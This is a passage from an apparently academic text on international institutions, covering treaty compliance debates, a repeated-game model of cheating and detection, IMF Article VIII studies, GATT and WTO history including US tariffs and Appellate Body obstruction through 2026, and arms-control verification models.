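As China grew more powerful, it became able to build institutions itself. Scott Kastner, Margaret Pearson and Chad Rector argued in *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018) that China's conduct toward an institution depends on how good its alternatives are and on whether other states think they need China. It may invest in the institution, withhold cooperation to win better terms, or accept the existing rules while contributing little.

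China co-founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with Russia and four Central Asian states in 2001, and led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. In May 2025, 33 states signed the founding convention of another Chinese initiative, the International Organization for Mediation, in Hong Kong. China holds about 26 percent of the votes in the infrastructure bank, and the most important decisions require 75 percent, so China can block them alone. It had been unable to get this power in older institutions. Governments agreed in 2010 to give China a larger share of votes in the International Monetary Fund, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

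Keohane's expectation that new institutions grow out of old ones fits the bank well. Its founders modelled its charter on those of existing development banks, hired a former World Bank lawyer to lead the drafting, and financed many early projects jointly with the World Bank. A rising power dissatisfied with its share of control may still want to keep most of the existing rules.

The list of members is harder to explain with Davis's theory. The United States urged its allies to stay out, and Japan did. But Britain, France, Germany, Australia and South Korea all became founding members, alongside India and Russia. Joining offered these American allies influence over a new lender and possible contracts for their firms, and the United States had threatened no serious penalty. Alliances may therefore predict membership better when the leading ally controls admission than when it is outside the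 institution and can only object.

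## Whether members comply, and what compliance shows

Most governments seem to comply with most of their treaties, but scholars disagree about whether the treaties are the reason.

### Breaches without cheating

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments often break treaties for reasons other than a calculation that they would gain by it. They assumed that states tend to keep their agreements, but offered this only as a useful working assumption because they doubted that anyone could measure the general level of compliance. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

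They gave reasons to find the assumption plausible. Governments have too little time to reconsider the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty, so officials follow the rule unless something important has changed. Anyone who proposes an outright breach has to persuade a bureaucracy that is used to obeying. States also need not sign treaties that don't suit them, and negotiators work to fit the terms to their governments' interests. Even some Realists accept that compliance is common. A 1998 review by the political scientist Beth Simmons lists Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century Realist, among them.

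Chayes and Chayes traced most breaches to three causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, so governments read it differently. A government may lack the money, skills or administrative control to do what it promised. The promised change may also take time, since a country that agrees to cut pollution cannot replace its power stations immediately.

Scholars call this the managerial view, because it treats a breach as a problem for the members to solve together. Its supporters recommend technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and more openness about what each member is doing. They consider sanctions costly and hard to organize. Retaliation in kind can also hurt states that complied. If one country overfishes and another does the same in response, the countries that kept to their quotas lose too.

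However, ambiguity and incapacity sometimes result from governments' own choices. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, pointed out that negotiators often write vague terms because they could not agree on clear ones, and that a government can later use the vagueness as an excuse. If ambiguity were just an oversight, states should be able to clear it up fairly easily once a dispute arose. Capacity also depends partly on how much a government chooses to spend. If members give financial help after every failure to comply, they create moral hazard by weakening the incentive to comply.

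### Depth

A more fundamental objection is that most treaties are easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high and that enforcement had played little part in it. They compared the managerial scholars to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras that lost three-quarters of their rehearsals play as accurately as others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

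A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what states would have done, researchers have to estimate it from conditions at the time of signing or from the earlier trend. For example, if tariffs were already falling by one percentage point a year, a treaty that cuts them by five points over five years has a depth of five points when measured against tariffs at signing, but zero when measured against the trend.

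Downs and his co-authors concluded that a high compliance rate may only mean that states avoid treaties they would be tempted to break. If so, the managerial remedies could work well for existing treaties but fail for more demanding ones.

### When a self-interested state keeps an agreement

Whether states can sustain a deeper agreement depends on how much they could gain by cheating, how soon the others would find out and what would happen then. The repeated prisoner's dilemma combines these factors in one model. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, it has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s, but scholars made little effort to specify how institutions provide information about compliance.

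Suppose two states are keeping an agreement, and each receives the reward *R* in every round. If one of them cheats, it receives the temptation payoff *T* for *k* rounds, until the other finds out. The other state then stops cooperating for good, and both receive the punishment payoff *P* from then on. As before, *d* is the weight each state gives to the next round compared with the present one. (Here *k* is a number of rounds, unlike in Grieco's formula.)

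Keeping the agreement forever is worth *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *T* for the first *k* rounds and *P* in all later ones, which adds up to [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). The state therefore keeps the agreement if

*R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ

Rearranging this gives

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other state detects cheating after one round, *d* must be at least 0.5. If detection takes three rounds, *d*³ must be at least 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.79. A government that values next year's benefits at 70 percent of this year's would therefore keep an agreement if the other state could detect cheating within a year, but not if detection took three years.

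A deeper agreement raises *T* because each state gains more by cheating while the other complies. The table shows the effect for a government with *d* = 0.8 when *R* stays at 3 and *P* at 1.

| Temptation payoff *T* | Minimum value of *d*ᵏ | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 3 rounds |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2 rounds |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 round |
| 12 | 0.82 | None |

In practice, a deeper agreement should also bring larger rewards. If *R* rose to 5 when *T* rose to 9, the minimum would still be 0.5. Deeper agreements need faster detection only if the gain from cheating, *T* − *R*, grows by a larger proportion than the loss from punishment, *R* − *P*.

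Downs and colleagues found that the temptation did grow faster in their model of a tariff treaty. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and value each period at 0.95 of the one before. Two periods of retaliation can protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

To deter cheating, detection also has to lead to some response. If a state kept receiving *T* after the others found out, it would cheat no matter how quickly they detected it. Managerial scholars can reply that exposure is itself unpleasant for a government. Embarrassment may deter a minor breach, but the larger the gain from cheating, the more embarrassment it would take to deter it.

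The rules on oil pollution from tankers show how hard it can be to separate the effects of transparency and penalties. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were much easier to check. States could also detain ships without the right certificate or bar them from port, and a day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. Managerial scholars credited the greater transparency, while Downs and his co-authors stressed the penalties. Both changed at the same time, so the case supports either explanation.

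The formula also assumes that states never mistake compliance for cheating. In reality, a false alarm can set off retaliation and counter-retaliation. States can guard against this by demanding more evidence before they respond, but collecting it takes time, which increases *k*. Good verification is valuable partly because it lets states respond quickly without punishing those that complied. Agreements on AI would also face this tension between responding quickly and avoiding false alarms.

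Punishment is harder still when the benefits of an agreement reach everyone. Members of a clean-air treaty cannot stop a polluting state from breathing the cleaner air. They may have to withhold something else, such as trade benefits, which supports Keohane's view that links between issues help sustain compliance. Each member also has less reason to bear the cost of punishing as membership grows.

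### Depth and enforcement in environmental treaties

If states believe this reasoning, they should attach stronger enforcement provisions to deeper treaties. In 1996, Downs and his co-authors thought strongly enforced treaties were too rare to test this properly. Two years later, Downs reported a first attempt, using 50 environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were vague about what would follow a breach, and only ten named a specific sanction, procedure, fine or form of domestic enforcement.

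The researchers scored the strength of each treaty's enforcement from its provisions. They scored depth by how much members' behaviour had changed between the treaty's signing and recent published accounts of its impact. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The correlation is strong, but it may depend heavily on the ten treaties with clear sanctions. The measure of depth is also crude, as Downs acknowledged, because it counts every change that followed a treaty as the treaty's effect. If a new technology made pollution cheaper to avoid, a treaty could appear deep even though it required little. The direction of causation is uncertain too. States may add sanctions to demanding treaties, as Downs argued, or sanctions may lead members to change their behaviour more. Either explanation would count against the view that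 enforcement is irrelevant.

Managerial scholars had pointed out that institutions rarely punish anyone. Rare punishment is compatible with both views, however, because a threat that deters violations does not have to be carried out.

Treaties with strong enforcement can still attract new members. Within the same set, Downs compared fourteen agreements that sought wide membership on undemanding terms with seven that began with fewer members and stronger enforcement. The typical agreement among the seven achieved deeper cooperation, and their membership grew by an average of 308 percent. That percentage is high partly because they started small. A treaty with five members would reach it by adding about fifteen.

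### Whether treaties change states or attract the compliant ones

A treaty may also have a good compliance record because the states that join it would have done what it requires anyway. Researchers call this a selection problem. Suppose 50 governments favour open payments and restrict them in 20 percent of years, while 50 others restrict them in 80 percent. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second join a treaty against restrictions, and it changes nobody's behaviour, members will restrict payments in 32 percent of years and non-members in 68 percent. The treaty will therefore seem to have a large effect.

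Researchers can test compliance by comparing International Monetary Fund members that have accepted Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement with members that have not. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports or interest due abroad. Other members can keep existing restrictions under transitional rules with no time limit. A government cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, and the Fund rarely punishes breaches.

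Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared the use of restrictions by countries that had and had not accepted Article VIII. She used data on 133 countries, averaging about 20 years each, and controlled for economic conditions and how long each country had gone without restrictions. The estimated probability of restrictions was 87 percent for a country that had not accepted Article VIII and 69 percent for an otherwise identical country that had. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction and had virtually disappeared after six years.

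Simmons attributed this pattern to reputation. A government that has recently lifted restrictions still has to convince investors that it will not bring them back. Pressure from the Fund is a less likely explanation, because countries that borrowed from it were more likely to have restrictions. Countries that had accepted Article VIII were also much more likely to break the rule when their neighbours did, perhaps because investors were less likely to single them out.

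Her results also limit the managerial explanation that states break rules because they lack the capacity to comply. Countries with more competent bureaucracies were more likely to break the rule, because running payment controls takes capable officials. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for doing something forbidden, though it may explain why a government fails to do something difficult.

Simmons acknowledged that countries chose whether to accept Article VIII, but her analysis of its effects did not model that choice. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined her data to address this. In the raw figures, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26 percent of years, compared with 76 percent for the others. But among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent in roughly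 the last four years before acceptance. One reason is that the Fund usually urged governments to remove restrictions before making the legal commitment.

Some causes of both decisions, such as a government's belief in liberal economic policy, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that allows unmeasured influences on acceptance to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restrictions. It has three equations, one for whether a country accepts the article and one each for restrictions among countries that have and have not accepted it. Among countries that had accepted, the estimated correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made them more likely to accept also tended to make them less likely to restrict payments. Once the model accounted for this, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own.

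Another possible explanation for the fall in restrictions before acceptance is that governments removed them to qualify for Article VIII status, in which case the institution influenced them before they accepted its rule. Von Stein thought this unlikely because restrictions became more common again after the year of acceptance, which would have damaged any reputation gained by removing them. Countries that eventually accepted had also behaved differently from the rest long before they did so. These are good reasons to think selection was important, but they don't rule out that some governments changed their policies to qualify.

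Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract compliant states and change their behaviour. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. They instead matched countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. But matching does not account for characteristics that researchers cannot measure, so it does not fully answer von Stein's point about them.

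The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, though it is almost certainly much smaller than the raw gap of 50 percentage points. Even a treaty that attracted only compliant states could help investors and other governments identify reliable partners, as Keohane described. This would work only if unreliable governments found it harder to join or faced worse consequences for breaking the rules.

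### What compliance shows about value

Full compliance with undemanding rules is weak evidence that states value an institution, and it does not show that the rules work. Chayes and Chayes noted that parties to the whaling convention fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Compliance is better evidence of what a state values when an unexpected change makes a rule harder to follow. A country that still allows payments abroad during a currency crisis must value something more than the foreign exchange it could save by restricting them. But it may value its standing with investors and care little about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) itself. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether the government defends the IMF's powers or contributes to its resources when it has no immediate need to impress investors.

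Breaches are also hard to interpret. According to Simmons, Britain restricted payments from 1967 to 1971, and France did so from 1969 to 1971 and again in 1983. Both remained in the Fund and later removed the restrictions. She did not check whether the Fund's board had temporarily approved each restriction, which would have made it legal. Her data show the United States complying fully with Article VIII, but it broke other parts of the postwar monetary arrangements during the period they cover. A country can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on which rule researchers count.

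Governments may design an institution to tolerate some breaches. Downs suggested that GATT's members kept its penalties mild because each expected to face strong domestic demands for protection at some point, without knowing when. The penalties had to discourage frequent breaches but let governments break the rules in an emergency. A member that did so might still want the agreement to survive.

A government's behavior after a breach can help show which explanation is right. If it admits the breach, offers compensation or returns to the rules, it probably still wants the institution to last. Concealment is harder to interpret. Japan hid many of its violations of the naval treaty of the 1920s, which suggests that it wanted the other powers to keep limiting their fleets while it broke the limits itself.

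The strongest evidence that states value an institution may come from their decisions about enforcement. When governments agreed in the 1990s that a losing party could no longer block the World Trade Organization's rulings, each accepted that it might lose future cases. A government that takes this risk has reason to value the other members' compliance more than its own freedom to break the rules.

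## Trade institutions and the major powers

Trade is the most favourable case for Keohane's claim, because a change in one country's tariff soon affects many others. Suppose the United States cuts its duty on French wine in return for a lower French duty on American cars. Italian winemakers lose American customers, so Italy asks for a cut too. If it gets a larger one than France did, France has lowered its car duty for an advantage it no longer has. The value of each bargain therefore depends on later bargains with other governments.

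### How GATT organized tariff bargaining

Under GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, a member that lowers a tariff for one country must lower it for all members. If France negotiates a tariff cut, it need not fear that Italy will get a better rate, but Italy gets the same cut without giving anything in return. To limit such free riding, governments mostly requested cuts on goods for which they were the main supplier, so that the country with the most to gain also made concessions in return. They also kept their offers provisional until they could see the whole package.

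The 23 governments that negotiated in Geneva in 1947 could have formed 253 pairs. They held 123 bilateral negotiations and agreed on about 45,000 tariff concessions, which covered roughly a fifth of world trade. A government that later withdrew a concession had to offer something of similar value, or its partners could withdraw concessions of their own. The Kennedy Round of 1964 to 1967 had 62 participants, who could form 1,891 pairs. The main industrial countries started from a common percentage cut and negotiated over the exceptions. This reduced the work of bargaining in the way Keohane had in mind, since each government could compare its offers with one formula instead of with every other bargain.

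### Why GATT survived and the International Trade Organization did not

GATT's founders expected it to become one part of a larger International Trade Organization. Fifty-three states signed the organization's charter in Havana in March 1948. It covered employment, investment, cartels and commodity prices as well as tariffs. President Harry Truman sent it to Congress in 1949 and gave up seeking approval in December 1950. Protectionists thought the charter would open the American market too far, while many business groups thought it gave foreign governments too many excuses to restrict trade. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States to approve the charter, and the organization never came into existence.

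GATT avoided this outcome because Truman could accept it under a tariff law Congress had already passed. Governments applied it only "provisionally", which let them keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its rules. The Havana charter covered more of the links between issues, so Keohane's theory can explain why governments wanted it, but each added subject gave some domestic group a reason to oppose it.

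GATT's history supports the second half of his claim better than the first. GATT had no staff of its own, so it used the secretariat of the interim commission that governments had created to prepare for the failed International Trade Organization. In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over GATT's rules and added others on services and intellectual property.

### What China and Russia paid to join

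China applied in 1986 to resume its place in GATT and entered the WTO in December 2001. It agreed to lower its average tariff ceilings to 8.9 percent on industrial goods and 15 percent on farm products, and to open banking, insurance and telecommunications to foreign firms. It also accepted terms that existing members did not face. For 12 years, other members could restrict sudden increases in imports from China. For 15 years, they could use prices from other countries to decide whether Chinese firms were dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which made it easier to impose extra duties.

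American tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed when China joined the World Trade Organization, because the United States already gave China most-favoured-nation treatment. But that treatment came up for renewal every year, and losing it would have raised the average tariff by about 30 percentage points. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017) that removing this threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. Much of the value of membership for China was therefore predictable access to its largest export market. Chinese reformers also wanted outside commitments to help them overcome resistance from state-owned firms.

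Russia applied for membership in 1993 and joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012. It agreed to reduce its average tariff ceiling to 7.8 percent, compared with actual tariffs of about 10 percent in 2011, and to cap its farm subsidies. It had less to gain from foreign markets than China did, because it mainly exported oil and gas, which face low tariffs. Jesper Jensen, Thomas Rutherford and David Tarr (2007) estimated that accession would be worth about 7 percent of Russian consumption in the medium term, mostly because Russia would open its service industries to foreign investors. Russia could have opened them without joining, but membership made the change harder to reverse and gave Russian steel and chemical exporters some protection against anti-dumping duties.

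China's greater dependence on export markets may help explain why it joined the World Trade Organization so much earlier than Russia, and on harsher terms. A political dispute also delayed Russia's entry, because Georgia withheld its consent until the two countries agreed in 2011 on how to monitor trade through two breakaway regions. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and several allies withdrew most-favoured-nation treatment from Russia, but it has remained a member.

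### Disputes and compliance

A WTO dispute begins with consultations. If they fail, a panel decides whether the defendant has broken the rules, and its report takes effect unless all members, including the winner, reject it. Until 2019, either side could first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and heard cases in groups of three. A losing government gets a reasonable period, often about a year, to change its policy. If it does not, the winner may raise tariffs against it in proportion to the continuing harm. The loser pays nothing for harm already done, so a government can protect an industry for several years before it faces any penalty.

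The major powers have used the WTO's dispute settlement system heavily. The United States has filed 124 complaints and the European Union 114, according to figures from the WTO's legal affairs director in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In a review of the system's first decade, the legal scholar William Davey put the rate of successful implementation at 83 percent. Most of the prominent failures involved the United States or the European Union.

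Each power's compliance rate depends on whether late or partial changes count as compliance. Retaliation is easier to count. By the end of 2019, WTO arbitrators had calculated how far complainants could retaliate over three European policies (on bananas, hormone-treated beef and aid to Airbus) and at least seven American ones, but no Chinese ones. The United States had also faced far more complaints, so its higher total does not mean that it complied at a lower rate.

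China has usually responded to WTO complaints, but not always adequately. In *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu examined 22 completed cases against China, including some that were settled, and found that it had taken some step toward opening its market in all but one. China lost a case over electronic payments in 2012, for example, but American Express did not receive a licence to clear card payments there until 2020.

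Rachel Brewster and Adam Chilton found in *Supplying Compliance* (2014) that the United States complied with WTO rulings more slowly and less reliably when Congress had to change a law than when the executive could act alone. In November 2026 the United States was still submitting progress reports on a steel case it had lost in 2001, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). In another case, it kept its cotton subsidies and paid Brazil about $147 million a year not to retaliate.

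### Whether membership raises trade

States' efforts to join and defend the WTO would be hard to explain if members gained nothing from it. The economist Andrew Rose raised this possibility in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004). He applied a gravity model, the standard kind that Gray used to predict trade within organizations, to 175 countries over about fifty years. In his main estimate, two members traded about 4 percent less than two otherwise similar countries outside GATT, a difference indistinguishable from zero. When he also controlled for each country's lasting characteristics, two members traded about 16 percent more.

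Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz argued in *Institutions in International Relations* (2007) that Rose had counted many participants as outsiders because he relied on formal membership. GATT's rights and duties also applied to many colonies, newly independent states and provisional members. After recoding these countries as participants, Goldstein and her colleagues found that participation had a large positive effect on trade.

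Miscoding participants as outsiders can hide part of the effect of participation on trade. Suppose pairs of participants trade 150 units on average and other pairs trade 100. If half the pairs that a researcher labels as outsiders are actually participants, the supposed outsiders average 125 units, and the apparent effect of participation falls from 50 percent to 20 percent.

Comparing members with outsiders can also hide benefits that both receive. A country that simplifies its customs rules when it joins makes trade easier for non-members too. In *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade*, Mario Larch and colleagues (2019) therefore compared international trade with trade inside each country. They estimated that membership raised trade between members by 171 percent and trade between members and non-members by 88 percent. A study that compared only these two kinds of trade would find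 a difference of about 44 percent (2.71 divided by 1.88) and miss the increase common to both.

The question is still open. Another analysis, by Silviano Esteve-Pérez and colleagues (2020), is subtitled *After All, Rose Was Right*. The recoding is persuasive because it corrects who was subject to the rules, but the estimates range from zero to 171 percent and depend heavily on the comparison group. Large benefits to non-members would also be a problem for Keohane's argument, since they reduce the reward for joining. China's case suggests that states might join anyway because outsiders have no legal right to keep their access.

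### The Appellate Body and the American tariffs

The strongest evidence against Keohane's claim is the conduct of the United States, the state that did most to create the trade regime. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one Appellate Body member in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked all new appointments. The terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, which left too few to hear a case (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitration in the WTO*, 2020). A government that loses before a panel can now "appeal into the void" to prevent the ruling from taking effect. Governments had done this 25 times by September 2026.

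The Biden administration continued to block appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. In November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. It argued that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted, and said it had identified 56 examples. Many of the rulings it objected to had limited its use of anti-dumping duties.

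President Trump's second-term tariffs are a broader challenge to trade rules. Their rates vary by country, which conflicts with most-favoured-nation treatment, and many exceed the ceilings the United States accepted in earlier negotiations. American court rulings and deadlines have forced the administration to change the tariffs' legal basis several times.

| Date | American law used | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
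| From April 2025 | Emergency powers act of 1977 | 10 percent on nearly all goods, with higher rates for about 60 countries |
| February to July 2026 | Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | 10 percent on most imports, for at most 150 days |
| From July 2026 | Section 301 of the same act | 10 or 12.5 percent on about 60 economies accused of tolerating goods made with forced labour |
| Proposed in November 2026 | Section 301 | 10 to 20 percent on 14 trading partners accused of excess industrial capacity |

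On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorize tariffs. The government had collected more than $133.5 billion under the law by mid-December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Analysis And Aftermath Of The Supreme Court's Decision Striking Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) reported that refunds returned nearly half of all US tariff revenue for fiscal 2026. The newest duties could take effect in January 2027, but public comments or further negotiations may change them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?*

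Yale's Budget Lab put the average American tariff at 2.5 percent in January 2025, 13.8 percent just before the ruling and 11.2 percent in November 2026. The proposed duties would raise it to 13.9 percent, according to 정 (2026), in *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망*. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, puts the current rate at about 7 percent after exemptions and importers' efforts to avoid the duties. That is still nearly three times the January 2025 rate.

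The United States paused its contributions to the WTO in early 2025, cleared its arrears by the end of that year and was behind again by March 2026. It then owed 23.09 million Swiss francs, about 11 percent of the annual budget, according to Portfolio's *Elmaradt az Egyesült Államok gigászi befizetése, példátlan válságba sodródott a világszervezet* (2026). The WTO planned to cut its 2026 spending from 204.9 million francs to 183.4 million until members paid. The arrears are weaker evidence of hostility than the tariffs, since 29 members, including Russia, were under penalties for late payment in March 2026.

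The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, also ended in March 2026 without a programme for reform. Members did not renew a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, so it expired. The United States had sought a permanent or very long extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). This dispute fits Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over lasting terms. The US position also shows that the United States still wanted WTO rules where they protected its software and streaming companies. According to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026), negotiations had moved so little by late November that the Director-General urged members to use 2027 to prepare for the 2028 conference.

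### Why the United States turned away

One explanation is that the WTO has become less valuable to the United States. According to dpa-AFX's *WTO Is Ineffective And Dysfunctional, Says USTR* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer argued after Yaoundé that the WTO had been "of no use" when Chinese imports damaged American manufacturing. He said Washington would act regionally, bilaterally or alone. Chinese imports did damage American manufacturing, though economists disagree about how much. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated that Chinese competition cost the United States between 2 million and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing.

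Acting alone also brought some results. More than 20 trading partners answered the 2025 tariffs with concessions or trade deals, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). A country with a very large market has a better outside option, and Keohane's cost-benefit rule allows for that. But his emphasis on density does not explain why the United States turned to acting alone when it did. American trade was still large, with $3.4 trillion in exports in 2025, and the country had had a large market for decades without using it this way.

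Concern about relative gains fits policy toward China better. China faces the highest proposed rate, 20 percent, on top of the 25 percent duties that have applied to some Chinese goods since 2018. Grieco's argument would also lead us to expect much gentler treatment of allies, because a government worried mainly about China's rise would have reason to keep them close. Yet the European Union, Japan and South Korea face 15 percent under the same proposal, and Singapore 10 percent. In September 2026 Trump also banned certain imports from Canada, a NATO ally, in a dispute over its treatment of American vehicles, dairy products and alcohol (McClelland and Wong 2026, *TPC Tariff Tracker*).

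Domestic politics best explains the breadth of the tariffs, because they rose sharply when the presidency changed hands, while trade and the balance of power changed little. Voter demand does not fully explain them, since more than 64 percent of American adults said Trump had gone too far with his latest tariffs in a poll reported in AP's *Trump sticks with tariffs even as US voters turn against them* (2026). His party lost both houses of Congress in November, and three weeks later his administration proposed more tariffs. It could because older laws give the president wide powers over trade, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto of a new law.

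Other American institutions have not shared his views, so there is no single American view of the WTO's value. The US Chamber of Commerce's representative at Yaoundé, Icso (2026), described the electronic tariff ban and reform as critical to preserving the rules-based trading system. According to *The US's tougher stance on multilateral formats* (Zaręba 2026), Congress had already rejected the administration's plan to cut funding for international organizations by up to 83 percent and agreed to a cut of about 10 percent.

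Partisan change explains US obstruction of the WTO's Appellate Body less well, since the Obama and Biden administrations obstructed appointments, as both Trump administrations did. The US objection to binding rulings seems more durable. The United States accepted compulsory dispute settlement when it expected to win most of the important cases, and later found that the rulings limited its own protection against imports. It therefore values this part of the WTO less, but it has not left the organization, which was not among the 66 bodies in the January 2026 withdrawal order.

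### How the other members responded

In April 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members started the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which lets participants appeal to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement had 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Britain, Japan and Canada belong to it, but the United States, India and Russia do not.

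The arrangement fits both halves of Keohane's claim. States with much trade to protect wanted appeals to continue, and they built the substitute on an arbitration clause already in the WTO's rules. By March 2026 it had decided only two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. That number understates its effect if participants settle or accept panel rulings because they can no longer block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Colombia, which lost part of the first appeal to the European Union, disagreed with some findings but promised to carry them out.

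Governments have also continued to use the ordinary dispute system. In the two years before March 2026, they brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other cases themselves. At Yaoundé, 66 members, including the European Union, agreed to apply an e-commerce agreement among themselves on an interim basis, according to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026).

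The WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 percent. Most governments, then, kept applying the rules to one another despite the American tariffs. This is good evidence that the rules can last at least several years without their founder's support, but weaker evidence that governments would make large sacrifices for them. Low tariffs also benefit governments' own exporters and consumers, and some governments that signed deals with Washington promised it better access than they give others. Even the European Union, after losing a case to Russia, blocked the ruling in 2020 by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the appeal. Russia had not joined the interim arrangement for appeals.

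## Arms control institutions and the major powers

Arms control is a much harder test of Keohane's claim than trade, because a government that disarms while its rival cheats may lose a war. If it opens its market too far, the country loses some sales and jobs, but the government can raise its tariffs again.

### Why security institutions are rare

*Security regimes* (Jervis, 1982) gives three reasons why states find it harder to build institutions for security than for economic matters. Security is more competitive, because the weapons that protect one state often threaten another. Mistakes are also harder to survive. Finally, governments have trouble judging how much security they have or need, whereas an exporter can count its sales.

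Jervis found one working example, the Concert of Europe. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers restrained their rivalry because they expected one another to do the same. They still followed their own interests, but took a broader and longer view of them than usual. The Concert came just after a ruinous general war, as Ikenberry's theory would predict. By 1854, however, Britain and France were fighting Russia in the Crimea.

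Keohane's idea of density applies to arms in an unusual way. Weapons can substitute for one another, so a limit on one kind affects the value of limits on the rest. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, navies competed in building cruisers, and in 1930 governments had to negotiate limits on those too. Such links give states a reason to want a wider framework. But they offer few opportunities for side-payments, because a government that fears attack will rarely accept weaker defences in return for cheaper imports.

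### The problem with inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that states refuse arms control because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it. Two rivals that both arm often end up with the same balance of power as before, so they would be better off agreeing on that balance and saving the money. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but it is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere if this didn't also make it easier to attack.

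In their model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own arms, or offers a division of what they are disputing. The monitored state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment may fail, in which case the state has to try again. If it succeeds, the new weapons become known and the state can demand a better division.

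An agreement without inspectors can deter cheating if

*d*[*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *dqG* − *c*

Here *q* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within the round, and *m* is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding the conflict. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapons than if it were punished, *c* is the cost of the attempt, and *d* is again the weight given to the next round. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the monitoring state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that it will detect the cheating and withdraw the reward.

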